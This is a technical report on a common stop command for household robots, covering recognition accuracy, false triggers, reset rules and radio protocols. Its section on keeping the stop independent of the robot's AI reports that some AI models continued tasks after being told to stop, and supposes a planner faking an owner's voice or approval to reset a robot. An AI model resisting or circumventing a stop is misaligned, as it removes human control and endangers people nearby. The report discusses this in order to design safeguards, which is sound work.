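None of these tests can rule out a failure rate of one in 20. Sangchai and colleagues tested "stop" only three times, once with each speaker. Their headline accuracy of 97.9% covers about 30 commands from each person, most of them longer orders such as picking up a red cube and placing it on a table.

Ding, Wang and colleagues measured how often the robot physically stopped as well as how often its software recognised the command. The software recognised 49 of the 50 spoken stops, but the robot stopped only 48 times. With gestures, the software recognised 47 and the robot stopped 46 times. Testing recognition alone would have missed one failure with speech and one with gestures. In a second set, which included some of the same trials, speech worked 47 times and gestures 48, so neither was clearly more reliable.

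*Assessing Traditional and Deep Learning Voice Recognition Models for Reliable Control* (Kolanur, Khyadad and colleagues, 2026) reports 93% accuracy for voice control of an industrial robot arm. The system recognised only "pick" and "place", and the researchers left "stop" for future work. They tested it on 200 recordings from a set of 40 AI-generated voices. Accuracy fell to 89% when the voice was ten times as powerful as the noise, and to 84% when it was about three times as powerful. In heavier noise the system confused the two words, because the noise masked the initial "p". The result is weak evidence of how well a robot would recognise a real person shouting "stop".

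The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Ten colleagues who each say "stop" 300 times provide weaker evidence than 3,000 strangers who each say it once, because a detector that fails on one person's voice will probably fail on it repeatedly. Hardware is easier to test in bulk. *Athena* (2026) reports a test in which a rescue robot's radio emergency stop was switched automatically 1,000 times in each of five settings. A laboratory can automate speech trials with loudspeakers, but it still has to record enough different people.

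### Children, accents, shouting and gestures

Robots often have the most trouble recognizing speech from the people who most need them to stop, such as young children. *Zero-Shot KWS for Children's Speech using Layer-Wise Features from SSL Models* (Kutum, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) describes a keyword detector trained on speech from 92 British adults and tested on 60 children. The test used 30 keywords, which did not include "stop". The miss rate was 8.3% for children aged 4 to 6, 5.0% for ages 7 to 9 and 4.8% for ages 10 to 13. The false-alarm probability was nearly ten times as high for the youngest group as for the oldest.

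These figures are a large improvement on an older method, which missed 68% of the keywords from the youngest group. But the children were reading aloud or speaking for recordings, and performance fell sharply when the researchers added noise. With crowd noise at about a third of the voice's power, the detector scored worse on the researchers' combined measure than a detector that never detected anything would.

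Recordings from real homes show a similar pattern. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports word error rates of 30% to 37% for adults in American homes and 21% to 111% for children, with the highest rates for the youngest. The rate can exceed 100% because a recogniser can insert words that nobody said. *Voice-Controlled Scratch for Children with (Motor) Disabilities* (2026) reports that slurred speech affects up to 78% of children with cerebral palsy and can reduce recognition accuracy to 50–60%.

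A frightened adult's speech is also hard to recognise. In *BERSting at the Screams*, Tuttösí, Dhillon and colleagues (2025) had 98 actors speak, shout and scream nonsense phrases at home, recorded with a phone in different places. Whisper medium, a widely used speech recogniser, got 39.8% of words wrong when the actors shouted and 24.2% when they did not. Its error rate rose from 24.9% with the phone near the body to 35.0% across the room and 45.1% outside the room. It was also higher for acted fear (35.7%) than for a neutral voice (23.2%).

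Shouting raises the pitch of a voice as well as its volume, and changes other features that speech recognisers rely on. Some models did far worse than others on shouted speech, and one had an error rate of 94.8%. The actors had varied regional accents, and 26 had non-native accents, but the published error rates are not broken down by accent, so they do not show which speakers a robot would fail to understand.

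These recognisers transcribed whole phrases, which is harder than detecting one word, and some of the phones were in bags or under a hand. The recognisers' error rates therefore can't be used to estimate how often a stop detector would miss a command, but they do show that a detector trained on calm speech needs a separate test with shouting.

Even less evidence supports camera-based gestures. *FR-GESTURE* (2026) contains 3,312 samples of 12 gestures that emergency workers could use to direct a robot from 1 to 7 m away. Only seven people made the gestures, too few to represent different bodies, clothes and ways of moving. The stop signal is a fist at head level, so a robot trained on this dataset would not learn the raised palm that a visitor is more likely to try.

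### False triggers across a million robots

Suppose a robot makes one false stop per 1,000 hours of speech, and people talk within range of its microphones for eight hours a day. The household would have about three false stops a year, which most people would probably accept. A million such robots would make 8,000 false stops a day, some of them while a robot was carrying hot food or lifting someone.

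Current wake-word research uses much looser limits than one false alarm per 1,000 hours. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026) sets its detector to allow up to 0.5 per hour (four in an eight-hour day), which is 500 times that limit. The noise study compares detectors at 0.1 per hour, which is 100 times that limit. The first paper's test is harsher than daily life because it plays unrelated words one after another with no silence between them. But it counts a detection as successful up to half a second after the word ends, and in that time a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel another half a metre.

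A detector that listens for distress in general, instead of one word, would cause more false stops. The phone system in *Smartphone Audio Based Distress Detection* (2026) sent about one false alarm every three hours, even after filtering. One volunteer accounted for a large share of them, so a detector can be unusable in one home even when its average over a few households looks acceptable.

The robot could ignore "stop" while idle, which would cut 8,000 false stops a day to 2,000 if it moved for only a quarter of those eight hours. It could also respond in two stages, slowing to a crawl on a weak match and stopping fully on a strong one or a second shout. A false trigger would then often cause only a brief slowdown, and a quiet or slurred "stop" would still slow the robot.

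The rule of three applies to hours as well as trials, so a laboratory needs about 3,000 hours of household sound without a false trigger to show that the false-trigger rate is below one per 1,000 hours. With ten robots, it could cover those hours in under two weeks, provided that it played different recordings to each.

### Why misses do not convert into a performance level

A miss rate does not translate well into a PL or SIL, the two scales for dangerous failures per hour, because the result depends on how often people give the command. Suppose a detector misses one command in 1,000. In a household that needs to stop the robot once a year, the detector fails about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour, which falls in the band for PL d. In a household that says "stop" twice a day, the same detector fails about 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, nearly 28 times the limit for PL c. The detector is equally reliable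 in both homes, and the second household has far more chances to discover its faults.

The two figures also describe different kinds of failure. For a switch, engineers start with the number of operations it survives before wearing out and the share of its failures that are dangerous. Duplicate contacts and automatic checks then reduce the risk. In the reference chain that Ding and colleagues cite, the figure for the emergency stop device is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour. A speech detector's recognition errors occur without any part breaking, so a self-test of its components would not find them.

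For functions needed no more than once a year, functional safety has another scale, based on the probability of failure on demand. This measure resembles a miss rate more closely, but its calculation also covers random component faults. A standard should therefore set a PL for the microphone, processor and wiring, and separate limits on how often recognition misses a command or triggers falsely under stated conditions.

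### What IEEE 2899.2 covers

IEEE 2899.2-2025 is the closest published standard. It was approved in September 2025 and published on 10 April 2026 (IEEE, 2026). According to its catalogue entry, it covers the functional safety and information security of speech control in household and similar electrical products, and sets out classes of speech control, technical requirements and test methods.

Two companion standards describe how to run such tests. IEEE 2899.1 specifies the listening room, including its size, echo, background noise and sound insulation. According to IEEE's *Speech Recognition and Interaction System for Smart Home*, IEEE 2899.3 covers how laboratories should record the test voices and household noise, including which equipment and file formats to use.

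The public descriptions of IEEE 2899.2 mention no stop command, robot or maximum miss rate. A proposal posted by BSI suggests that such limits are still lacking. The proposal, for a speech recognition standard in the IEC 60730 series on automatic controls for household appliances, argues that no applicable safety standard sets quantitative tests for false recognition and false wake-up. Drafters should check the full text of IEEE 2899.2 before relying on that claim. Even if the claim is right, the room and recording methods in IEEE 2899.2 would save them a good deal of work.

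### An outline test protocol

A test for a common stop command could use the IEEE room and recording methods. IEC's *Automatic speech recognition* (2025), a technical report, classifies real-life conditions by noise, echo, accent and vocabulary, and could help define the test conditions. The numbers below are proposals for a committee to adjust.

1. Record at least 300 people for each language, none of whom contributed to the detector's training. Include at least 60 each of young children, older people, people with non-native accents, people with slurred speech and other adults. Each person should both say and shout the word.
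2. Play 3,000 of these recordings to the robot in a quiet room while it moves, from different directions and up to 5 m away. A pass with no misses would support a limit of one in 1,000 for this set of voices. At 20 seconds a trial, this takes about 17 hours.
3. Repeat the test with an extractor fan, a television, a crying child and the robot's noisiest task. Use at least 300 trials for each noise, which is enough to support a limit of one miss in 100 if there are none.
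4. Measure the time from the start of the word to the stop request, and count anything over 0.8 seconds as a miss. In a smaller set of trials, measure the full distance to a standstill.
5. Play 3,000 hours of household sound without a stop command. Include phrases such as "bus stop", similar-sounding names and children's games. A pass with no false triggers would support a limit of one per 1,000 hours.
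6. Cover the microphone, disconnect the internet and overload the main computer. The stop should still work, or the robot should detect the fault, warn people and slow down or stop.
7. Publish the results for each group of speakers, and repeat the relevant tests after any change to the detector, microphones, fans or casing.

The results for each group matter because a detector can do well overall and still fail often for one group. If the detector recognises all 60 young children tested, the laboratory can be 95% confident only that it would fail on fewer than about 5% of such children. Showing a lower failure rate would require testing more children. Live trials should also check whether the loudspeaker recordings give realistic results, since people recorded in a booth are not truly frightened.

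To test gestures, the laboratory can use people of different heights, skin tones and clothing instead of different voices, and poor light and partly hidden hands instead of noise. It should also test signals from all sides of the robot and count those outside the camera's view as misses, because otherwise a robot that can see only forwards could pass.

Until a detector passes a test like this, speech can only supplement a button. The best results so far still allow about one failed stop in ten, and ISO 13850 assumes a manual device. The maker should not count the spoken stop when calculating whether the button, controller and motors reach the required performance level (PL).

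A stop button can also fail because of the person using it, and its calculated failure rate leaves this out. In *Somatic Safety*, the woman who stopped the robot arm was unsure whether she had pressed the button properly. She had also worried about interrupting a dancer who was enjoying the session. A person can shout "stop" sooner than they can press a button, and can repeat it at once, so a spoken command is worth having alongside the button.

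## Deciding who may stop the robot and who may start it again

Even a robot that recognises every stop command needs a rule about whose commands to obey. One view is that it should stop for anyone present. The other is that it should stop only for people the household has approved, because some people will misuse a command that works for everyone.

### Stopping for anyone, or only for approved people

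Checking who gave the stop command takes time. In the kitchen example, the robot stopped about half a metre from the child. At 1.5 m/s, it would have covered that distance in a third of a second, so a check that took longer would have let it reach the child.

A voice check can also reject people the robot knows. If it rejects one in 50 of their commands, and the detector misses one in 1,000, the robot would fail to stop for about 21 in 1,000 commands from the family. The check would probably reject shouts more often, because people register their voices while calm. It would also shut out visitors, new babysitters and most small children, who may be the ones in danger.

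One reason to restrict who may stop a robot is that a standard would make the command public. A burglar could use it to halt a robot on patrol, and a prankster could shout it through a window. If a television advert containing the command reached ten million homes, and one in a hundred had a robot working within earshot, 100,000 robots would stop at once. Eide and Holt warn that falsified signals in a robot's monitoring system can force dangerous stops, and a recorded shout could do the same.

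People who depend on a robot have the most to lose if anyone can stop it. If a woman cannot get out of bed without one, an abusive partner could leave her there with a single word and later claim that he was worried about her safety. Supporters of restricting who can stop a robot can also cite the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could create a hazard. For mobile machinery, it also requires measures against unauthorised use of the controls where necessary. Whether the Regulation covers a particular household robot is a separate legal question, but its rules are a useful model.

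### Three households

In a home with toddlers, a stop command that only certain people can use could fail when it is most needed. The person who needs it may be a new babysitter who sees the robot reach for a child, or a two-year-old whose fingers are trapped. If anyone can use the command, a toddler may discover that a word freezes the robot and keep repeating it. The parents can send the robot to another room, but the robot must not learn to ignore the child. The European Union's regulation already bars a robot from changing its own safety settings in ways that could create a hazard.

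Adults also need an everyday pause that requires no reset, so that they don't use the emergency command for convenience. According to the machinery safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 standards for industrial robots include a "normal stop" partly to reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

If the command worked only for the woman who needs help getting out of bed and her regular carers, a new carer from her agency could see the robot's arm slipping and be unable to stop it. The limit also would not protect her from her partner. He lives there, so the robot would probably treat him as an approved user, and he may even have set up the account.

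She needs a way to restart the robot from bed that nobody else in the household can disable. If the robot stays stopped for, say, fifteen minutes while she is waiting for help, it should call someone she has chosen. It should also keep a record of every stop that she can show to a doctor or social worker. No rule about stop commands can prevent her partner from interrupting her every morning or unplugging the charger.

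The case for restricting who may stop a robot is strongest for security robots, because people buy them to deal with intruders. If a burglar can stop the robot with a word, it can no longer follow him from room to room, but its camera and alarm should keep running, so it would still record him. Over its lifetime, the robot will probably encounter more returning teenagers, neighbours with keys and paramedics than burglars. A robot strong enough to block a burglar's way could also injure a paramedic, so the paramedic must be able to stop it.

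An open command is the better choice in all three homes, though only narrowly for the woman in bed, whose safety depends on how easily she can start the robot again.

### The crane rule

Building sites in the United States already let anyone signal a crane to stop. The federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, requires a crane operator to obey a stop signal "irrespective of who gives it". The accompanying rules, OSHA's *Signals—general requirements* (2012), let only one person at a time direct a crane, except for stops, and require anyone who notices a safety problem to give the stop signal. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operating Practices* likewise require operators to take signals only from the appointed person but to obey a stop from anyone.

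When OSHA issued the rule in 2010, it explained that anyone on a site may notice a hazard the operator cannot see, and that an immediate stop may be the only way to avoid it. Nobody commented on the provision during the consultation.

A neighbouring provision, which lets operators halt work over any safety concern, did meet objections. Two commenters wanted to limit it to possible breaches of specific crane rules, and one of them feared abuse. OSHA refused because operators might hesitate if they were unsure whether a rule covered their concern, and it chose to rely on their good faith. The visitor in the kitchen likewise shouldn't have to decide whether a moving pan counts as an emergency before she stops the robot.

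The open rule is workable on a building site for several reasons. The employer controls who comes in and can discipline anyone who stops a crane for fun. Everyone can learn the same gestures from a chart that OSHA requires on the crane or near the lift. According to OSHA's *Standard Hand Signals*, the signal for an emergency stop is both arms held out to the sides, palms down, and swung back and forth. The operator is trained and can tell a colleague's signal from a voice on the radio. Stopping a crane costs money, but no one depends on the crane for daily needs such as getting out of bed.

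The crane rule is a weaker precedent for a common spoken command. OSHA chose not to standardise spoken signals because crews used different phrases for the same instruction, and it told each crew to agree on its words before starting work. A visitor doesn't agree on words with the household before entering, so she needs one that has already been settled.

Canada has a narrower rule for equipment that moves materials. Justice Canada's *Canada Occupational Health and Safety Regulations* (2006) require the operator to obey an emergency stop signal from anyone the employer has granted access to the workplace. The household equivalent would be anyone a resident has let in, including visitors but not burglars. That fairly describes who ought to use the command, but a robot has no quick and reliable way to check whether a resident let someone in, so it should obey everyone present.

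### Restarting only after someone has looked

Crane rules are much stricter about starting again. If an operator stops because of a safety problem and needs to discuss it with the signal person, work cannot resume until both agree that the problem is resolved. If the operator refuses a load because of a safety concern, the lift cannot go ahead until a qualified person finds that there was no hazard or that someone has corrected the hazard.

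The European Union's regulation makes a similar distinction. When a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. This is because a needless stop usually only wastes time, whereas restarting too early can injure someone whose hand is still in the gripper. Eide and Holt apply the same principle to a robot's permissions, which the system can reduce automatically but only a human review can expand.

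According to the safety equipment maker Pilz, ISO 13850 requires people to reset an emergency stop at the device that triggered it, so they may not reset it from a central control room, even in a plant with many linked machines. Whoever resets the stop must therefore go to the place where someone saw the danger. A shouted stop has no button to return to, so the best substitute is a reset control on the robot's body, where a person can usually see the gripper, the load and most of the surrounding floor.

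The person restarting a robot may still miss a child sitting behind it. If an operator cannot check the whole danger zone and the machine cannot prevent a start while someone is in it, the European Union's regulation requires a warning sound or light before the machine starts, early enough for people to get away or prevent the start. A household robot should give this warning every time it restarts after an emergency stop.

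Toddlers should not be able to reset the robot, but ISO 13850 advises against emergency stop buttons that need a key for release. *Intended resetting*, a guide from the switch maker IDEC, explains that someone may leave the key in the button and the next person to hit it could injure a hand. For factories, IDEC suggests that each worker in the danger zone put a personal padlock on the pressed button so that nobody else can restart the machine. At home, residents could reset the robot by entering a PIN on it or holding a small electronic tag against it.

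The woman in bed needs an exception because she cannot walk over to the robot. She should have her own reset switch that works whenever the robot is in view. ISO 13850 (ISO, 2015) has a clause on resetting stops from cableless controls, which drafters should read before writing this exception. The rules on who may reset a robot could go in the cybersecurity clause on managing access privilege in the draft revision of ISO 13482, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (ISO, 2024).

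Resetting the robot must also be quick. Eide and Holt argue that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to hide problems. Similarly, if a household has to spend ten minutes restarting the robot after every stray "stop", someone will cover the microphone to prevent further interruptions.

After the reset, the robot should wait for a new instruction, because resuming its old task may take it straight back to the child. The European Union's regulation lets machines in automatic mode restart by themselves after a stoppage if this creates no hazard, which is reasonable for a vacuum that paused for a cat. After an emergency stop, however, the regulation, like ISO 13850, does not let the reset itself restart the machine. A common stop command should follow that rule.

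### Remote operators, absent owners and software updates

A remote operator might be an employee of the manufacturer who steers the robot through a difficult chore. For autonomous mobile machinery, the European Union's regulation allows a remote supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only with a direct or indirect view of the machine and its working area. Requiring a view makes sense for starting, but it would prevent someone whose video had frozen from stopping the robot. A household standard should require the view only for starting and moving. A remote operator also should not be able to reset a stop that someone in the home called for, because the operator's steering may have frightened them.

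An owner who is away may want to stop the robot for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a change in dinner plans. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes withdrawing a robot's authority from responding to a fault or hazard, and warns that stopping partway through an action can create new risks. The app should therefore have both an emergency stop and an "end task" button that lets the robot put down any pan it is holding before it stops.

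Restrictions make sense for commands from outside the home. A former partner who still has the password could disable the robot from another city, and someone that far away is unlikely to be the first to notice a child in its path. Only current account holders should be able to send a remote stop. They should not be able to remotely reset a stop triggered at home, even if they can see through the robot's camera, because the camera may not show what is behind the robot or why someone shouted. If a television triggers the stop in an empty house, the robot should therefore stay stopped until someone is home to reset it.

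A software update must not clear a stop, even if it reboots the robot. The safety controller therefore needs to store the stop in memory that survives a reboot or a flat battery. The European Union's regulation also requires a deliberate human action to start a machine after a significant change in operating conditions, subject to the exception for automatic mode. An update that changes how the robot moves arguably counts as such a change.

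An update could also make the robot harder to stop, for instance by raising the confidence its detector needs before it treats a shout as a stop command. The Regulation requires the machine to keep a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload, and national authorities can ask to see it. Investigators could use the log to find out which version was running when someone got hurt.

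A stopped robot may ask to resume by saying, "The child has gone. Shall I carry on?" If it failed to notice the child before, its report that the child has left is weak evidence, and someone busy in the next room may say yes without checking. A spoken "yes" should therefore not reset the robot, and someone has to come and look first. The robot can still usefully report that it is holding hot water and has forty minutes of battery left.

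### Keeping the stop independent of the robot's AI

The AI model that plans a robot's chores should have no control over whether the robot stops. In tests, some AI models have continued a task after people told them to stop. Even a model that normally obeys could calculate that a pan the robot is carrying would be safer in the sink, and have the robot take it there before stopping.

A direct connection from the stop detector to the safety controller solves only part of this problem. The model must also be unable to change the stop words, adjust the detector or reset the robot. Resets are the hardest to protect. A model with access to the owner's phone could approve a restart in the app, and one with access to a loudspeaker could imitate the owner's voice. A second robot with hands could press the reset button. IDEC quotes ISO 13850 as requiring "intentional human action" for a reset. A PIN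 or tag would prevent most of these resets, as long as nobody gives it to a robot.

Some robots need software to stop safely. The humanoid in the Siemens study, for example, relied on its own balancing software to stay upright. Ding and colleagues gave it an onboard obstacle stop but left this out of their safety argument, partly because they had not established that it was independent. A robot holding a person also needs software to work out which forces it can safely release. The manufacturer should keep all this stopping software separate from the task planner and test it as part of the stop function.

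A draft clause could read:

> The stop shall not depend on the agreement, interpretation or continued operation of any software that plans or selects the robot's tasks. Such software may trigger a stop but shall not be able to prevent, delay, end or reset one, or change any setting that affects one.

To test compliance, a laboratory could replace the task planner with a program that continuously commands full-speed movement, and then give the stop command. The robot should stop within the same time and distance as before. Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing a robot's authorisation at random points in a task and comparing its behaviour with the approved plan. The laboratory should also give the stop command at random points, because a robot that stops reliably on an empty floor may not do so while lifting a pan.

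## Sending one stop signal by radio to robots of every brand

A radio signal can stop a robot that cannot see or hear the person trying to stop it. For one button to work on every brand, makers would have to agree on a radio technology, a message format, a way to address one robot or all the robots nearby, a way for a robot to acknowledge the command, and a rule for what a robot does when it loses contact.

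### Stop commands in existing protocols

Several protocols already let one controller pause or stop machines from different makers, but none guarantees that the machine will obey.

In homes, the main candidate is Matter, a shared language for smart-home devices. Version 1.5.1, as reproduced in the open-source library Matter.js, has a general "Stop" command. A device that supports the command stops if it is at a point where stopping is safe or permitted. Otherwise it returns an error and takes no further action. That is reasonable for a washing machine full of water, but it would let a robot reject an emergency stop while it was still moving a pan.

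The Connectivity Standards Alliance has deprecated the Start and Stop commands in the part of Matter that covers how robot vacuums operate, according to the revision history in its *RVC Operational State*. The Matter.js version of that part has only "pause", "resume" and "go home". Matter 1.6, released in June 2026, added no new device categories, according to the alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. A new feature lets a thermostat check a request against the user's preferences and decline it, which is the opposite of what an emergency stop needs. Google's *Smart Home StartStop Trait Schema*, which covers vacuums and other appliances, also lets a device report that it cannot pause in its current state.

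Factory robots have a stronger rule. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), known as VDA 5050, comes from the German car industry and lets one control system direct robots of many makes. Every robot must support a pause command, which ends automatic driving at once, although any action that the robot cannot pause continues. The network does not check that the command arrives. A robot that loses its connection keeps driving to the last waypoint the control system released. A site can also allow a remote command to restart a robot that someone paused with a switch on its body. VDA states that the interface is not a safety standard, and the interface includes an emergency stop only as a condition that the robot reports.

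ISO 21423, *Robotics — Industrial mobile robots — Communications and interoperability*, published on 14 October 2026, contains no safety requirements and excludes consumer robots. The standard from MassRobotics, an American industry group, began with two messages, one for setup and one for status, according to Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots*. Choi, of the robot navigation company BlueBotics, says people use the MassRobotics standard only to observe robots.

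A large buyer can require more from suppliers than these protocols do. The *RoMi-H CHART Framework*, from Changi General Hospital in Singapore, requires suppliers to provide the commands that the hospital's shared system needs to control their machines in an emergency. It also requires the sender to store each message until the receiver confirms it. That rule would need a time limit for stop commands, because a command held for ten minutes could stop a robot long after the danger had passed.

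### Choosing a radio

Adopting Matter would leave the choice of radio open. *The Shift to TCP*, in Microwaves & RF, explains that Matter separates the application from the radio, so the same command can travel over Wi-Fi, Ethernet or Thread, a low-power network in which devices relay one another's messages. The ranges and delays in the table are typical for a home with interior walls, but no specification guarantees them.

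| Radio | Reach indoors | Usual delay | Power needed by a button | Presence in homes | Can a visitor use it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth Low Energy | 10–30 m | Tens of milliseconds | Coin cell lasts months or years | Nearly every phone and many robots | Yes, by broadcasting |
| Wi-Fi | Most of a home, through the router | A few milliseconds; hundreds on a busy network | Needs regular charging | Almost every home with internet | Only with the password |
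| Thread | 10–30 m per step, further through relays | Tens of milliseconds, more with each relay | Coin cell lasts months or years | Homes with a suitable smart hub | Only after joining the network |
| Ultra-wideband | 10–30 m, less through walls and bodies | A few milliseconds | Small rechargeable or replaceable battery | Some phones and car keys; few robots | Yes, if makers agree on a protocol |

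Bluetooth is the best starting point because a visitor's phone can broadcast a short message without joining a network, and the robot may already have a receiver. Unitree's robots, "like many robots", use Bluetooth when an owner first connects them to Wi-Fi, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. Wi-Fi suits a wall switch that residents have already set up, but a stop command that depends on the router won't work if the router fails.

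Ultra-wideband would be a useful addition because it can measure the distance between sender and robot to within about 10 cm. It also works at higher frequencies than Bluetooth, Thread and much Wi-Fi, which share the band around 2.4 GHz with microwave ovens. Interference in that band could block a Bluetooth button and a Thread backup at the same time.

### Stopping when the signal ends

In most industrial radio stops, the sender regularly transmits a message that means "all is well", called a heartbeat, and the machine stops when it no longer receives it. The machine can therefore stop even if a stop message doesn't get through. *Wireless Emergency Stop Systems*, by Cattron, a maker of industrial remote controls, describes the principle that losing communication must automatically lead to a safe condition.

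IEC published a standard for cableless machine controls, IEC 62745, in 2017, and national committees voted on a draft second edition between November 2025 and February 2026. The draft distinguishes an active stop, in which the sender transmits a stop signal, from a passive stop, in which the machine stops because the receiver no longer gets a valid signal. A flat battery, interference or an operator who walks out of range therefore stops the machine. When nobody is giving commands, the sender can transmit "neutral frames", which maintain the link without moving anything. After a lost signal, the machine may not start again until it has received a neutral frame and a person has taken a deliberate action.

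The draft sets a minimum of PL c or SIL 1, with enough duplication that one fault does not disable the stop. Industrial products can be rated much higher; DOLD's *Wireless Emergency Stop* lists PL e and SIL 3 for a handheld system. According to the draft, IEC 60204-1 does not accept a radio stop as a machine's only emergency stop, however reliable it is, so every robot would still need a button on its body.

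A heartbeat causes needless stops when messages go missing by chance. Suppose the sender transmits every 100 milliseconds and the robot stops after three losses in a row. If each message has the same independent probability p of going missing, the average number of messages before a stop is:

(1 − p³) ÷ [p³ × (1 − p)]

At 1% loss this comes to about 1.01 million messages, or 28 hours. A robot that moves for two hours a day would make a needless stop every two weeks, which most households could live with. At 5% loss the average is about 8,420 messages, or 14 minutes, which means 4.3 stops an hour. (Multiplying the 36,000 messages sent in an hour by p³ gives 4.5, but that counts a run of four losses twice.)

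In practice, message losses are rarely independent. A running microwave oven, a neighbour's large download or the robot rolling behind a fridge can make it miss several messages in a row. The last column of the table is for a robot that still loses 1% of messages overall, but in bursts averaging five messages.

| Robot stops after | Distance covered first, at 1 m/s | 1% loss, independent | 5% loss, independent | 1% loss, in bursts |
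|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 losses | 0.2 m | Every 17 minutes | Every 42 seconds | Every minute |
| 3 losses | 0.3 m | Every 28 hours | Every 14 minutes | Every 1.3 minutes |
| 5 losses | 0.5 m | Every 32 years | Every 4 days | Every 2 minutes |
| 10 losses | 1 m | Practically never | Practically never | Every 6 minutes |

With the three-loss rule, the same 1% loss causes one needless stop every 28 hours if the losses are independent, and about 46 an hour if they come in these bursts. Waiting for more losses therefore prevents far fewer needless stops than the figures for independent losses suggest, and it lets the robot travel further before it brakes. Bursts can also reduce needless stops, since the robot would stop only once if all of a day's losses fell in one 14-minute outage. A committee choosing the limit would need recordings of lost messages from real homes, because the average loss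 rate alone is almost useless for predicting how often robots would stop needlessly.

### Sending only when someone presses

A button can instead transmit only when pressed, repeating the stop message until the robots acknowledge it. This avoids needless stops and saves the battery. With the bursts in the table, only about one press in 1,000 would fail to get a message through within the first second.

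If a radio stop button's battery dies, or a software update breaks the robot's receiver, nobody finds out until someone needs to stop the robot. A moving robot could therefore broadcast its presence by radio once a second, and the button could show a green light while it receives those broadcasts. The light would go out if the button's battery died or the robot moved out of range, but it would not prove that the robot could receive the button's signal. A brief two-way test every few minutes could check that.

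The robot also needs to acknowledge the command twice, once when it receives the message and again when it has come to rest, because a robot that receives a stop command may still fail to stop. If no reply arrives within about 0.3 seconds, the button should vibrate or sound an alarm so that the person knows to shout or step in. When several robots are moving, the button should compare the replies with the announcements it has received and warn the person if a reply is missing.

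Phones suit the press-only design because their operating systems often suspend apps in the background, which would interrupt a heartbeat signal. A robot that relied on a heartbeat signal from a visitor's phone would also stop when she went home. To meet the single-action rule in ISO 13850, the phone would need a dedicated button or a control that works while the phone is locked. Phone makers would have to provide either one, because a robot company's app cannot.

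A resident with quadriplegia who relies on a radio switch is at greater risk from a silent failure, so that switch should send a regular heartbeat signal. But a full stop after every brief interruption in the signal could strand him. If the heartbeat disappears for 0.3 seconds, the robot could move very slowly, keep its arms away from people and announce the fault, then stop if contact does not return within a few seconds. If the robot is holding him, it should keep supporting his weight throughout. IEC's draft requires a stop when the valid signal is absent, so a household standard would need an explicit exception to allow this period of slow movement.

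A recent product could give radio and spoken stops the physical reset that ISO 13850 expects. Automation World's *Assisted Emergency Stop* (2026) describes an IDEC button with an electromagnet inside. A remote signal energises the magnet, which moves the button into its latched position, as if someone had pressed it by hand. A person then has to pull or twist the button to reset it. The magnet needs power, so the receiver should also trigger the stop directly.

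### What the message contains

The message should only be able to stop robots. It would need a format version, a target, something to show that it is recent, and proof of which device sent it. If the format has no "resume" or other commands, a flaw in it could at worst cause unwanted or missed stops.

The target field is the hardest to define. IEC's draft requires measures, such as a unique address code, to ensure that a command affects only the intended receiver, but a visitor does not know the robot's address. Industrial equipment already offers group controls as well as one-to-one pairing, as *Dold Launches RE 6900 Wireless Safety System for Industrial Cells* notes, but an installer sets up those groups beforehand. A household standard could define three targets: one named robot, every robot in one home, and every robot nearby.

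A stop signal sent to all nearby robots would often reach the neighbours' robots too. A signal with a range of 10 m covers about 314 m² on one floor, or roughly four flats of 80 m², as well as flats above and below. One remedy is to let visitors collect the home's group code by tapping a tag in the hall with their phone, so that they stop only their host's robots. The tag could use the same short-range radio as Matter 1.6, which already lets people set up a device by holding a phone close to it, as MacRumors' *Matter 1.6 Announced With NFC Setup, Cross-Ecosystem Device Sharing, and Smarter Thermostats* (2026) describes. Infrared, which IEC 62745 also covers, does not pass through walls, so an infrared button would stop only robots in the same room. However, the signal needs a fairly clear path to the robot, and few phones have an infrared transmitter.

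Proving who sent the message makes it longer, since a digital signature takes 64 bytes in common schemes. With the signature, the sender's certificate and the other fields, the message would be about 180 bytes, compared with perhaps 30 without the signature and certificate. IEC's draft assumes that interference corrupts one bit in every 1,000 unless the maker can prove a better figure. At that rate, and with no error correction, a 30-byte message arrives intact 79% of the time and a 180-byte message only 24% of the time. If errors were random and the long message were sent ten times, about one press in 15 would still fail to stop the robot. With fifty copies, about one in 700,000 would fail. Sending fifty copies takes a second at one every 20 milliseconds. Error correction would shorten that, and drafters should probably require it.

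A receiver must also reject damaged messages. The draft limits the rate of undetected errors to 1% of the stop function's permitted failure rate. This error rate is the chance of an undetected error in one message, multiplied by the number of safety messages per hour and the number of receivers listening. For a PL d stop with ten heartbeats a second and 30 robots in range, no more than about one message in 10¹⁴ may contain an undetected error. An ordinary 32-bit checksum is far too weak to meet this limit, but the digital signature meets it easily.

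### Forged, repeated and jammed signals

If robots obey an open message from anyone, one transmitter could stop every robot in a building, but limiting the command to paired devices would prevent strangers from using it at all. IEC's draft requires a barrier to unauthorised use, such as a key switch or an access code. A standard for a common stop command would have to relax that rule, but only for stopping.

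Recent flaws in humanoid robots show that when a wireless link can do more than stop a robot, attackers can use it to take control. In September 2025 IEEE Spectrum reported a Bluetooth flaw that let attackers take complete control of several Unitree humanoids and four-legged robots. An infected robot could automatically infect others in range. Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* adds that all G1 humanoids and some other Unitree models shared one built-in encryption key. In August 2026 The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* described two more flaws, one of which let an attacker within Bluetooth range take over the computer that controls the robot's walking. Unitree had not confirmed which software version fixed them.

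These cases suggest that the stop receiver should be a separate circuit that accepts only stop messages of a fixed length. An attacker who controlled the main computer could not then switch off the receiver, or get into the main computer by attacking the receiver first. Makers should not all use the same receiver software, because a single flaw would then affect robots of every brand.

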